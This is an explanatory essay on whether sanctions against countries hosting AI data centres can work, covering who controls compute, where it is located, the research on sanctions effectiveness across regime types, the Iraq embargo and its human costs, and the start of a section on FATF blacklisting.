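# Do sanctions on countries and regions that host AI compute work?

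## What a collective sanction is and who controls AI compute

A sanction is a penalty, usually economic, that a government or coalition of governments (the sender) imposes on a foreign country, firm or person (the target) whose conduct it objects to. AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that hold them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has since extended its controls to other countries where such chips are located. A data centre uses the local grid and needs local permits, so a sender that objects to what happens inside might put pressure on the host jurisdiction, the country or region where the data centre is located. Whether that works depends heavily on who controls the chips, and a host government often has less control over them than its authority over the land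 would imply.

### Collective, targeted and secondary sanctions

A collective sanction penalises a whole jurisdiction for what some of its firms or officials do. The US trade embargo on Cuba, in force since 1962, for example, hurts Cuban shopkeepers who have no say in Cuban policy. A targeted sanction names persons, firms or goods. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Other companies in Shenzhen could still buy those goods as before. A secondary sanction penalises third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target. Under a US law of December 2011, foreign banks could lose their accounts in the United States if they did significant business with Iran's central bank.

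Export controls can be collective or targeted. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need prior permission, according to DIGITIMES's *美國限制中國AI算力外援 星馬資料中心遭波及* (2026). This measure is collective because it applies according to the destination country, though it is mild because BIS can still grant licences.

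A sender can use any of these tools for coercion, to change the target's decision, or for denial, to keep a capability from the target whatever it decides. US chip controls on China are mainly denial. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes them as an effort to preserve the US advantage by limiting China's access to advanced chips, which does not require Beijing's agreement. Such a control can succeed as denial by leaving Chinese developers short of chips for years, yet fail as coercion because Beijing does not change its decisions. It may even push Beijing further from what the sender wants. Egan warns that heavy reliance on restrictions encourages rival supply chains, and points to the nearly $100 billion that China is investing in its own chip industry through a state fund. Coercion can also succeed without denial, when a host changes its rules under threat and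 never loses a shipment.

Coercion and denial also call for different designs. A coercive sanction needs terms for lifting it, because a host that expects the penalty to continue after it complies has no reason to comply. A sender that wants to deny the host a capability does not want to offer such terms, because lifting the control would give the host that capability. A rule that tries to do both tends to leave the host unsure which behaviour would end it.

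### Four parties who can decide how a data centre is used

The host government has legal authority over the territory. It grants or withholds building permits and grid connections, and as a last resort it can cut the power or send in the police. Its bargaining position is strongest before a site opens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre and found that opening one year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or over 5% of its total value. By that estimate, a company should be willing to pay at least double US electricity prices to open a year sooner. Once the site is running, the government has fewer mild options, since cutting the power stops every tenant in the building, including those who have done nothing wrong.

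The operator is the company that runs the site day to day or sells cloud access to it. It can record how much computing power each customer uses, and it can suspend or refuse customers. The chip supplier acts earlier, by deciding who can buy chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a supplier can exclude buyers because chips are physical objects, whereas nobody can exclude people from an algorithm in the same way. A small number of firms dominate the key steps of chip production, and this concentration has not eased since 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all AI computing power traces back to one chip foundry in Taiwan. But a supplier's power is mostly over future deliveries, because chips already installed keep working. Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement built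 into the hardware as one way to control installed chips, but caution that the policies and technologies they survey vary greatly in readiness.

Customers who rent the machines also have some control, because they decide what to train on them. Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Renting makes it easier for customers to move elsewhere and lets them use chips they could not lawfully import. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian news site iG, describes Chinese firms legally renting US chips in Malaysia. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2026. The institute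 says this capacity is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely disclose their customers.

Different companies can hold these roles at a single site. Epoch AI's table of large AI clusters from May 2025 includes a planned site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was expected to lease and pass on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The table also lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and run in partnership with several US companies, so asking which country "has" the compute there is not very useful. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split between headquarters and location across the wider AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in it, while Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They caution that neither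 a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control by itself.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide the best available count of operators in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which catalogues 775 data centre projects in 123 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, separately for each of 193 countries whether it had any "sovereign compute projects", which they defined to include data centres, supercomputers and partnerships with large companies. They then traced the results to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry by hand. The collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and covers $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Most projects had no published chip count, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

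A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country itself | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
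| Other foreign country | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US firms run fewer than one in five projects, but their projects are the more expensive ones. Excluding projects with no known operator, the US share of the value rises to about 75%. Richardson and colleagues also put the foreign-operated share of all value at roughly 53%. That figure is the sum of the US and Chinese rows, and the Chinese row includes Chinese firms' sites inside China, so the actual foreign-operated share must be somewhat lower.

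The dataset also has more serious limitations. More than a third of the value has no listed operator, partly because planned sites often have not announced one. Little public information is available on Chinese projects. The search prompt may also have biased the sample toward American firms, because it mentions partnerships with large companies, which would tend to produce more of them in the results, and the largest cloud companies are American. The data also predate the Gulf deals of 2025. The dataset therefore supports the claim that US firms run a large part of the valuable compute outside the United States, but not a precise percentage for any one host today.

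International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. A US cloud company with a site in another country therefore answers to two governments. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues distinguish such a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. Their table shows which governments can give orders, but not whose order would win in a conflict. The host still has power, since 12% of the projects ran into serious setbacks, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was among the most common causes.

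The United States may not need a collective sanction when an American company runs the site, because the US government can give orders to the company instead of hurting the host's economy in the hope that the host will pass the order on. Richardson and colleagues estimate that US authority could reach about 76% of global computing capacity in this way, counting the 54% on US soil and the 48% of the remainder that US firms operate (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Pressure on the host matters more for the rest, for instance in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where they found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator. Senders other than the United States lack this option and would have to put pressure on hosts much more often.

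### Where the computing power is

The most recent country figures, from an October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The US share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, relays Epoch AI's yearly breakdown, in which the United States received 60 to 63% of new computing power from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

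An earlier count, based on large clusters instead of shipments, found a similar distribution. As of May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. The Federal Reserve (2026), which plotted the same kind of data, told readers to treat China's figures as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The 54% US share that Richardson and colleagues used comes from a 2025 count by the market research firm Synergy Research Group of capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. It does not compete with Epoch AI's estimate because it does not measure AI chips in particular.

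Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The two largest hosts of AI compute, the United States and China, are also the world's two largest economies, and together they hold about four-fifths of it. Germany and Japan are also very large economies but host little. Because most compute is in the United States and China, it is hard to govern AI by sanctioning hosts. A coalition that imposed a trade penalty on either country would take heavy losses itself, and either could retaliate. A coalition could put pressure on small hosts that import all their chips without losing much itself, but most of the world's AI compute is elsewhere. Sanctions on small hosts might still have a small effect if a developer that has lost access to a large host tries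 to move to a small one.

### From a loss in the jurisdiction to an order in the data centre

A collective sanction affects a data centre only indirectly. For it to work, the jurisdiction must lose something, the loss must put pressure on its decision-makers, they must give the operator an order, and the operator must obey.

Withholding chips is, for now, a fairly easy way to inflict a loss on a host. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project for which they had processor information, so a host cut off from US technology has few alternative suppliers. But the loss is mostly of future business, because builders, landowners and utilities miss out on the next site while the existing one keeps earning money.

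The people who lose must also matter to the ruler. Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition. If the losers belong to it, the ruler hears about the sanction quickly. If they do not, or if the ruler can compensate the few who do, the economy can suffer for years without any change in policy. Even rulers under pressure will give way only if complying would hurt them less than holding out and they trust the sender to lift the sanction afterwards.

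The sender's demand makes the most difference at the stage where the host government orders the operator to act. A host government can close a data centre, but it will find it much harder to make the operator stop one training run and leave the other tenants alone. It would need to know who is renting and what they are doing, and the operator may be a foreign company that also answers to its own government. Shutting a site down is therefore easier for the host to administer than supervising it, although the host loses more. Even if the order is carried out, the customer may rent elsewhere.

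All four steps have to hold, so even modest doubts about each one make the whole sequence much less likely to succeed. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of holding once the previous steps had held, the whole sequence would succeed about 24% of the time.

A targeted sanction on the operator or the customer avoids most of this. The best argument for a collective sanction is that the sender often does not know whom to target. Cloud customers are hard to identify, and a blacklisted firm can reappear under a new name or rent through an intermediary, which a country cannot do. Penalising the host country gives its government, the one party with inspectors and police on the spot, a reason to find out who is using the chips. The strength of that argument depends on whether the government could find out if it tried.

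### How researchers decide whether a sanction worked

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues (2007) set out the standard method for scoring sanctions in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They rate each case's outcome from 1 (outright failure) to 4 (full achievement of the sender's goal), and the sanction's contribution to that outcome from 1 (negative) to 4 (decisive). They multiply the two ratings and count a score of 9 or more, out of a possible 16, as a success.

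The second mark, for the sanction's contribution, can decide whether a case counts as a success. Suppose a host closes a data centre six months after a sanction, which earns a 4 for outcome. If the site was closing anyway because the grid could not supply it, the sanction contributed little and earns a 2, and the product of 8 is below the threshold of 9. A partial concession (3) to which the sanction contributed substantially (3) just meets the threshold. The contribution mark is also harder to assign because it requires a judgement about what the target would have done without the sanction. The outcome mark depends on the goal. Hufbauer and colleagues include weakening a target's military potential among the goals they score, so a measure can count as a success at denial even when the target has conceded nothing. Anyone quoting a success rate for chip controls should state which goal it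 refers to.

A dataset of imposed sanctions also misses much of what sanctions achieve. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target which expects to give in eventually does better to give in at the threat, before sanctions do any harm. Sanctions are then imposed disproportionately on stubborn targets. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 40 targets yield to the threat and 15 of the other 60 yield after sanctions are imposed. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions would count 15 successes in 60, or 25%, although the sender got its way in 55 of the 100 disputes.

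Later researchers have also collected threats, but only those that somebody made public. Threats that fail and that the sender quietly drops are missing too, so including the missing cases would not only add successes. The problem is likely to be severe for chips, because an official who can refuse a licence may never need to. If the applicant changes its plans after a phone call, the public record shows an ordinary approved export.

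## Sanctions against rulers who do not answer to voters

A sender that penalises a whole country for one firm's conduct assumes that people inside the country can stop the firm more easily than outsiders can. Legal scholars and sociologists have studied the same assumption in smaller groups, asking when it makes sense to punish a group for what one member did.

### When a punished group polices itself

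In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that punishing a group can make sense when its members can identify and restrain the wrongdoer better than the punisher can, even if the punisher does not believe that all of them are guilty. The penalty gives them a reason to do the policing themselves. Under frankpledge in medieval England, for example, the Crown sorted men into groups of about ten and fined the whole group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime. A man's neighbours usually had a better idea of where he was than a royal official did.

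Under frankpledge, neighbours could watch and restrain one another, but hardly anyone in a host jurisdiction can do the same with the users of AI compute. A shopkeeper who lives next to a data centre cannot see what its customers are computing or stop them. Her government might be able to do both, if it has the staff and legal powers. A penalty on the population therefore works only if some part of the population can first get the government to act, a step that frankpledge did not need.

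The group may also unite against the punisher. In *Collective Sanctions and Compliance Norms* (1990), the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn worked out when this happens. When everyone is punished for one member's conduct, each member has a reason to influence how the others behave, either towards obedience or towards resistance. Suppose a penalty costs each member $10. If obeying costs each of them $4, they are all better off when everybody obeys, and they will press anyone who does not. If obeying costs $15, they would rather take the penalty. A member who helps the punisher enforce the rule then costs each of the others $5, so they have a reason to silence him. A similar reversal can occur when incentives are aimed at individuals. In the computational experiments of *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, rewarding individuals for serving the collective good sometimes led group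 members to enforce norms against it.

The content of the demand matters as much as the size of the penalty. A host loses little by keeping records of large cloud customers, but closing its data centres would mean losing the industry, which gives the government, the operators and the builders a shared interest in resisting.

### Whose losses a ruler has to make good

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, explains why some rulers can ignore losses that would bring down others. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a large coalition cannot afford to pay each member separately and has to offer things that benefit everyone, such as a growing economy. A leader with a small coalition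 can give its members contracts, licences and cash. If the selectorate is much larger than the coalition, coalition members are easy to replace, so they tend to stay loyal for fear that a new leader would leave them out.

Suppose two countries have 10 million adults each, and a sanction costs each country $1 billion a year, or $100 per adult. The first ruler needs the votes of half the adults. Compensating those 5 million people would cost $500 million, or another $100 from every adult in the other half. The second ruler needs the support of 500 officers, officials and businessmen. Even if each of them loses $100,000, a thousand times as much as everyone else, compensating them costs only $50 million, or about $5 from each of the other adults.

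Von Soest (2023), in *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, concludes from the research that the make-up of a ruling coalition affects its behaviour more than its size does. A chip ban will immediately affect a coalition that includes the owners of the national cloud company, but will barely affect one of the same size made up of generals who live off the defence budget. A ruler can compensate a data centre owner for lost rent, but if he wants a national AI industry, paying his supporters will not get him the chips.

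*Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) shows that aiming at the 500 and sparing everyone else, as the example suggests a sender should do, is right only for some targets. In the paper's formal model, a ruler cares about an elite and the rest of the population, but gives the elite's welfare a greater weight, α. The ruler's payoff is α log(elite income) + log(everyone else's income). After a sanction, the ruler can tax the population and give the money to the elite, though some of it may be lost in the transfer.

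Suppose that both groups start with an income of 100 and that α is 3. If transfers are free, the ruler moves 50 from the population to the elite before any sanction, leaving the elite with 150 and the population with 50. A targeted sanction that takes 20 from the elite leads the ruler to tax the population more, and the incomes end up at 135 and 45. A broad sanction that takes 10 from each group leads to the same incomes. Because the ruler spreads the loss the same way whichever group it hits first, the sender might as well choose the sanction that does the most damage for the least effort, which Davis assumes is the broad one.

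The result changes if half of every transfer is lost. The elite then ends up with 97.5 after the targeted sanction and about 101 after the broad one, and the rest of the population also does worse under the targeted one. Targeting is therefore better against a government that cannot easily tax its people. Davis's example is North Korea, where the export bans of 2016 and later hurt officials on the state payroll. The government struggled to make up their losses because much of the population worked in informal markets that the state could not tax. North Korean negotiators asked for relief from exactly these sanctions in 2019, which is good evidence that the sanctions hurt the right people. North Korea still kept its nuclear weapons.

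Davis's model supports collective sanctions against rich and well-administered hosts, which can shift losses at will. It does not show that such sanctions would work, because Davis assumes that the sender can always impose enough pain to make the target give in, and asks only which kind of sanction achieves this at lower cost.

### How often sanctions have worked

In the third edition of their study of sanctions from the First World War to 2000, Hufbauer and colleagues rated about one in three as successful, using their own scoring method. The success rate was about one in two when the sender wanted a modest policy change, and much lower for goals such as stopping a military campaign.

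The political scientist Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He reviewed the 40 successes that Hufbauer's team had found among 115 cases and accepted only 5, or about 4% of all cases. He credited military force for 18 of the others, found no real concession in 8, reclassified 6 as trade disputes and thought 3 were impossible to judge. Von Soest describes Pape's threshold as very high and perhaps unrealistic, since Pape counted a sanction as successful only if the target conceded completely. Neither success rate transfers directly to AI chips. The cases include wars, coups and hostage disputes, and a sender that wants customer records from a data centre is asking for much less than most senders in the data did.

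Demarais (2022), in *Why Sanctions Don't Work Against Dictatorships*, argues that successful sanctions share several features, including narrow demands. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Turkey over the detention of an American pastor, and Turkey released him two months later. The leaders of Cuba and North Korea, by contrast, have faced demands that amount to giving up power, which would put them at risk of prison or death. Demarais also reports that nearly 90% of effective US sanctions since the 1950s were against states with multiparty elections. Because this figure is a share of the successes, it doesn't show that sanctions succeed more often against multiparty states. It would also be 90% if sanctions worked equally often against all states and multiparty states had received nine-tenths of them.

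David Lektzian and Mark Souva (2007) addressed that problem more directly in *An Institutional Theory of Sanctions Onset and Success*. They jointly studied which countries senders choose to sanction and which sanctions succeed. They found that democracies are more likely to concede, and argued that the sender has to hurt the target's winning coalition politically. A large economic loss may do little political damage to that coalition.

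In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005), Nikolay Marinov studied a large panel of leaders from 1947 to 1999 and found that sanctions raised a leader's risk of losing office in a given year by about 28%. That would raise a 10% risk to about 13%. Marinov argues that sanctions can coerce a leader only if they threaten his hold on office. But a leader who fears for his position may respond with arrests instead of concessions, and von Soest reports solid evidence that sanctions tend to increase state repression.

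The UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, scored UN sanctions separately for each purpose they were meant to serve. Its results, published in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016) by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, cover 63 episodes since the early 1990s. The sanctions were effective at changing the target's behaviour (coercion, in the terms used for AI chips) in about 10% of episodes, and at constraining what it could do (denial) in a little over a quarter. Denial succeeded more than twice as often as coercion but still failed in most episodes.

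### Personalist, military and single-party rulers

Political scientists usually sort dictatorships by who controls access to office. In a personalist regime, one leader decides who gets a post. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who rules. In a single-party regime, a party controls both posts and policies.

Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) used these categories in *Dealing with Tyranny*, with data on authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. They found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power, whether through a coup or a more orderly exit, and had little effect on leaders of military and single-party regimes. They argue that a personalist ruler often pays his supporters from foreign aid or export earnings, which sanctions can cut off, while party and military regimes can raise taxes and spend more on rewards for supporters and on the police.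 Escribà-Folch and Wright later added the qualification that oil revenue protects dictatorships of every kind.

Peksen (2019), in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, found that military and single-party regimes were less likely than democracies to concede to sanctions. Personalist regimes did not differ significantly from democracies, so a ruler who never faces a real election may still be about as easy to coerce as a democratic leader.

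Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026), in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, used newer data on 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018, including suspensions of foreign aid, which most datasets leave out or mix with other measures. They counted an episode as a success if the target gave in to at least part of the demands, and used a linear regression to relate success to regime type and income per head. The table gives the estimated difference from a democracy with the same income, in percentage points, calculated from their coefficients. The episode counts cover only regimes of a single type, while the regression also includes mixed regimes, which it counts under more than one type.

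| Regime type | Episodes | Chance of success compared with a democracy, all sanctions | The same, aid suspensions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-party | 27 | −39 points | −43 points |
| Military | 22 | −33 points | −40 points |
| Personalist | 110 | −14 points | −12 points |
| Monarchy | 6 | +16 points | −93 points |

The rows for party and personalist regimes fit the earlier studies. The military result is less robust, since it disappeared when Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti used another classification of regimes. The monarchy row is close to useless. Six episodes are too few to support an estimate, and the sign for all sanctions flips when the regression controls for the size of the economy instead of income per head. This gap matters for AI compute because the remaining monarchies with real power are mostly in the Persian Gulf, and their ruling families are among the most eager buyers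 of AI chips.

Each additional $10,000 of income per head lowered the estimated chance of success by about 15 percentage points. Extended in a straight line, the estimate reaches zero a little above $50,000 per head even for a democracy, so it is not reliable at incomes that high. Most of the targets in the data are poor, with Fiji, Libya and Haiti near the top of the list. Of the five countries in the US chip rule of November 2026, Thailand and Indonesia appear a few times, while Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil do not appear.

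Income no longer had a protective effect when Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti looked only at aid suspensions. They think this is because a rich country under a trade sanction can find other trading partners, who profit from the business, whereas hardly anyone volunteers to replace a donor. A chip ban is more like an aid suspension than an ordinary trade sanction in this respect, as long as there are few alternatives to US-designed processors. But losing chips would not leave a poor government unable to pay its officials, as losing aid can.

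Malawi is an example of how quickly a personalist regime can give way. Hastings Banda had ruled the country since independence in 1964 and kept supporters loyal with stakes in the tobacco and sugar monopolies. In the spring of 1992, after his government cracked down on protesters, Western donors suspended most aid until he accepted democratic reform. The currency lost 22% of its value and the economy shrank by more than 7%. Banda asked China and North Korea for money, without success. That October he announced a referendum on multiparty politics, and he lost the presidential election of 1994. But the protests had begun before the donors acted, after the country's Catholic bishops called for greater freedom. Malawi is therefore better evidence that an aid cut can help bring down a ruler who is already in trouble than that it can threaten a secure one.

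### Why the regime comparisons may mislead

All these studies compare countries that senders chose to sanction, and those choices are not random. Von Soest cites survey research in which Americans favoured coercive measures against personalist, oil-rich countries with few ties to the United States, which are among the least promising targets. If governments follow public opinion, the data will include many sanctions that were unlikely to work from the start.

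Targets also affect which cases enter the data, because some give in when threatened and are never sanctioned, as Drezner pointed out. This could distort the comparison between regimes. If democratic leaders are good at judging when a threat is serious, the reasonable ones settle early and only the stubborn ones are sanctioned, so democracies look harder to coerce than they are. A personalist ruler surrounded by flatterers may misjudge the threat and concede only after the sanction begins. His concession would then count as a success for sanctions, although a better-informed ruler would have given in sooner. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti left out threats because including them would have added many more cases of economic sanctions than of aid suspensions.

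Escribà-Folch and Wright, and also Peksen, tried to correct for selection with models that first estimate which countries are likely to receive sanctions and then estimate the outcome. These models allow for the possibility that some unmeasured trait, such as a ruler's stubbornness, could affect both. The correction is most convincing if the researcher has a variable that affects whether a country receives sanctions but does not otherwise affect whether it concedes. Such variables are very hard to find in international politics, because nearly everything that draws a sender's attention to a country also affects how the dispute ends.

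Studies using different datasets and methods have found that personalist regimes yield to sanctions more readily than party regimes, so the difference is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain. None of these studies covers a demand like supervising a data centre, which would not threaten the ruler's position and would be hard for outsiders to check.

### Sanctioned firms and the people behind them

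A government can protect firms as well as supporters. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema studied this using data on Russian companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In a 2017 working paper, they estimated that, compared with similar companies that were not sanctioned, the average sanctioned company lost about a third of its operating revenue, over half of its asset value and about a third of its employees.

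These averages conceal large differences between firms. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) found that sanctioned companies the Russian government considered strategic systematically outperformed other sanctioned companies. The paper attributes this to state protection. A government can shield a firm with contracts, loans or capital, but taxpayers then bear the cost, much as in Davis's model. Over time, that cost may limit how many firms the government can protect. Because the cost falls outside the firm, a sender that sees little damage in a sanctioned firm's accounts may wrongly conclude that the sanction cost the target country nothing.

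A host government would very likely treat its leading AI company as strategically important. If sanctions cut the company's revenue, the government could make up the loss, but it could not so easily replace chips the company was barred from buying. Sanctions that block goods are harder to offset than sanctions that cut off money, unless the company can buy the same goods through a middleman.

The sender might do better to hurt influential people who have no stake in the disputed conduct. Von Soest describes research on such "innocent bystanders", meaning businesspeople with foreign connections and political influence. Someone who profits from the conduct will accept some losses to continue it, but a hotel owner or an airline gains nothing from what happens in a data centre, so even a small loss gives them a reason to lobby against the conduct. This is perhaps the best argument for a collective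 sanction on a host whose ruler listens to business, because a sanction on the data centre company alone would not give these people a reason to lobby. The argument depends on businesspeople being free to complain. In a harsher dictatorship, a businessman who urges the ruler to give in to foreigners may lose his property or freedom, so he may say nothing even if the sanction is ruining him.

Sanctions on members of the elite can also change how power is shared inside the regime. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, 2026) models a ruler who fears both his own elite and the masses. The ruler decides how much power to delegate to the elite, whose members then fight for him, walk away or attempt a coup. According to the Hertie School's description of the model, delegation is risky because the ruler cannot observe how loyal the elite is, and an elite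 with more power can both serve him better and overthrow him more easily.

Wong and colleagues find that sanctions on individuals can lead a ruler to delegate more power or less, depending on how far he trusts the elite. Delegating more leads to coups and repression, while delegating less leads to liberalisation. They illustrate both outcomes with case studies. Their model covers political change, not compliance with a particular demand, so it cannot be used to predict whether a minister will order an inspection of a data centre. It suggests that a sender needs to know something about trust inside the ruling group before it sanctions anyone in it, but outsiders rarely have that knowledge.

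### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

Iraq was under the most complete collective sanction of recent decades, and its case shows that the same measure can work very differently as coercion and as denial. The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with the country in August 1990, four days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. The ban did not get the army out, and a US-led coalition expelled it by force early in 1991. That April the Council kept the sanctions in place and said it would end the ban on Iraqi exports only once Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, under international inspection.

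A UN panel reported in 1999 that Iraq's national income may have fallen by nearly two-thirds in 1991, as oil production dropped by 85%. Part of the loss came from coalition bombing, which had wrecked power stations and factories, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the sanctions. Either way, the loss was far greater than anything a chip ban could inflict.

Saddam's winning coalition was small, and he behaved much as selectorate theory predicts. In 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine under UN control. His government refused and did not accept a similar offer until 1996. Meanwhile it rationed food, which made ordinary families more dependent on the state, and by 2003 about 60% of Iraqis relied on the rations. The oil-for-food programme that began in December 1996 also gave the government new ways to raise money. An independent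 inquiry led by Paul Volcker found in 2005 that the government had collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges through the programme. It had made about $11 billion more by smuggling oil outside it. This money was ample for keeping a few thousand supporters loyal, though it was a small sum for a country of some 25 million people.

The sanctions did much better at restricting Iraq's weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons that the US government had said were there. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and essentially destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. It also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild these capabilities once the sanctions were gone. The American sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that sanctions deserve much of the credit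 because they pushed Iraq into accepting inspections, kept most oil revenue out of the government's hands and blocked imports that it needed to rebuild its weapons.

Their argument is persuasive about the overall result but less so about how much sanctions contributed to it. Inspectors destroyed weapons and equipment during the 1990s, and the United States and Britain patrolled large parts of Iraq's airspace and bombed military sites in 1998. The embargo denied Iraq the money to rebuild, but without inspectors Iraq might still have rebuilt some things with smuggled parts, because the countries imposing an embargo cannot use it to find out what is happening inside a building.

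The sanctions were less effective as coercion because their terms were unclear. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. The following year Congress made it US policy to support efforts to remove Saddam. He therefore had little to gain from proving that he had disarmed. This may help explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors who would mostly have found nothing, though Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons.

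Chip controls, like the most effective part of the Iraq sanctions, restrict imports that are hard to make at home, and they can do so without closing the rest of the economy. But Iraq needed new imports to rebuild its weapons programmes, while a host that already has a large stock of chips can keep using them for years. Inspectors also reported to the Security Council on what Iraq had, but no international body checks what is being trained in data centres.

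### What broad sanctions cost the population

For years, the best-known claim about the Iraq sanctions was that they had killed half a million children. The figure comes from household surveys that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, conducted in 1999. In the parts of the country under Saddam Hussein's control, the surveys showed that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in child mortality had continued.

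Several large surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise in child mortality in the 1990s. In *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017), Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government, which had helped carry out the 1999 survey in its part of the country, had manipulated the results. The later surveys are imperfect because they relied on mothers' memories of births and deaths many years earlier, but their results are much closer to one another than to the 1999 figures. The half-million figure is very probably wrong, though Iraqis did lose jobs, savings and decent medical care because of the embargo. A government under sanctions has a strong reason to exaggerate the harm, so a sender should expect exaggeration in any figures that government supplies.

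Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot made a much broader estimate in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025. They compared death rates by age group in periods with and without sanctions, using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They found that unilateral sanctions, meaning those without UN backing, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000), which is similar to the annual toll of armed conflict. Young children accounted for a large share of the deaths. The association was strongest for economic sanctions and for US sanctions, and they found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions.

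These numbers deserve attention, but the confidence interval understates their uncertainty. Senders tend to sanction countries during coups, wars and economic collapses, which raise death rates on their own. Rodríguez and his co-authors used several statistical methods to separate the effects, but none can fully rule out that some of the deaths would have happened anyway. Death rates in poor countries are often estimated from models rather than counted, and the confidence interval does not capture all of that uncertainty. The annual total also applies average effects to very different kinds of sanctions. The finding on UN sanctions, for instance, is probably weak evidence about the sanctions on Iraq, because most UN sanctions since the 1990s have been arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans.

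The estimate does not apply to a licence requirement for AI chips, because that would not cut off food or medicine. It becomes relevant if the chip rule fails and a coalition moves on to restricting trade or banking with the whole host country. Those restrictions can reduce the government's income and make medicine harder to import, and they would first harm people who have no connection to the data centre.

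## Blacklisting countries that host money laundering

For more than 20 years, a group of governments has pressured whole countries over money laundering by private firms inside them, in most cases without restricting the countries' trade. Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. The bank or company agent that handles the money earns a fee, the host country collects licence fees and taxes, and most of the harm falls on the countries where the crimes took place. A country that hosts AI compute would be in a similar position if a foreign customer used a local data centre for something dangerous.

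The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write common rules against money laundering. It later added rules against the financing of terrorism. FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak controls, the grey list and the black list. It cannot fine a country or close a bank, and it leaves most of the response to others.

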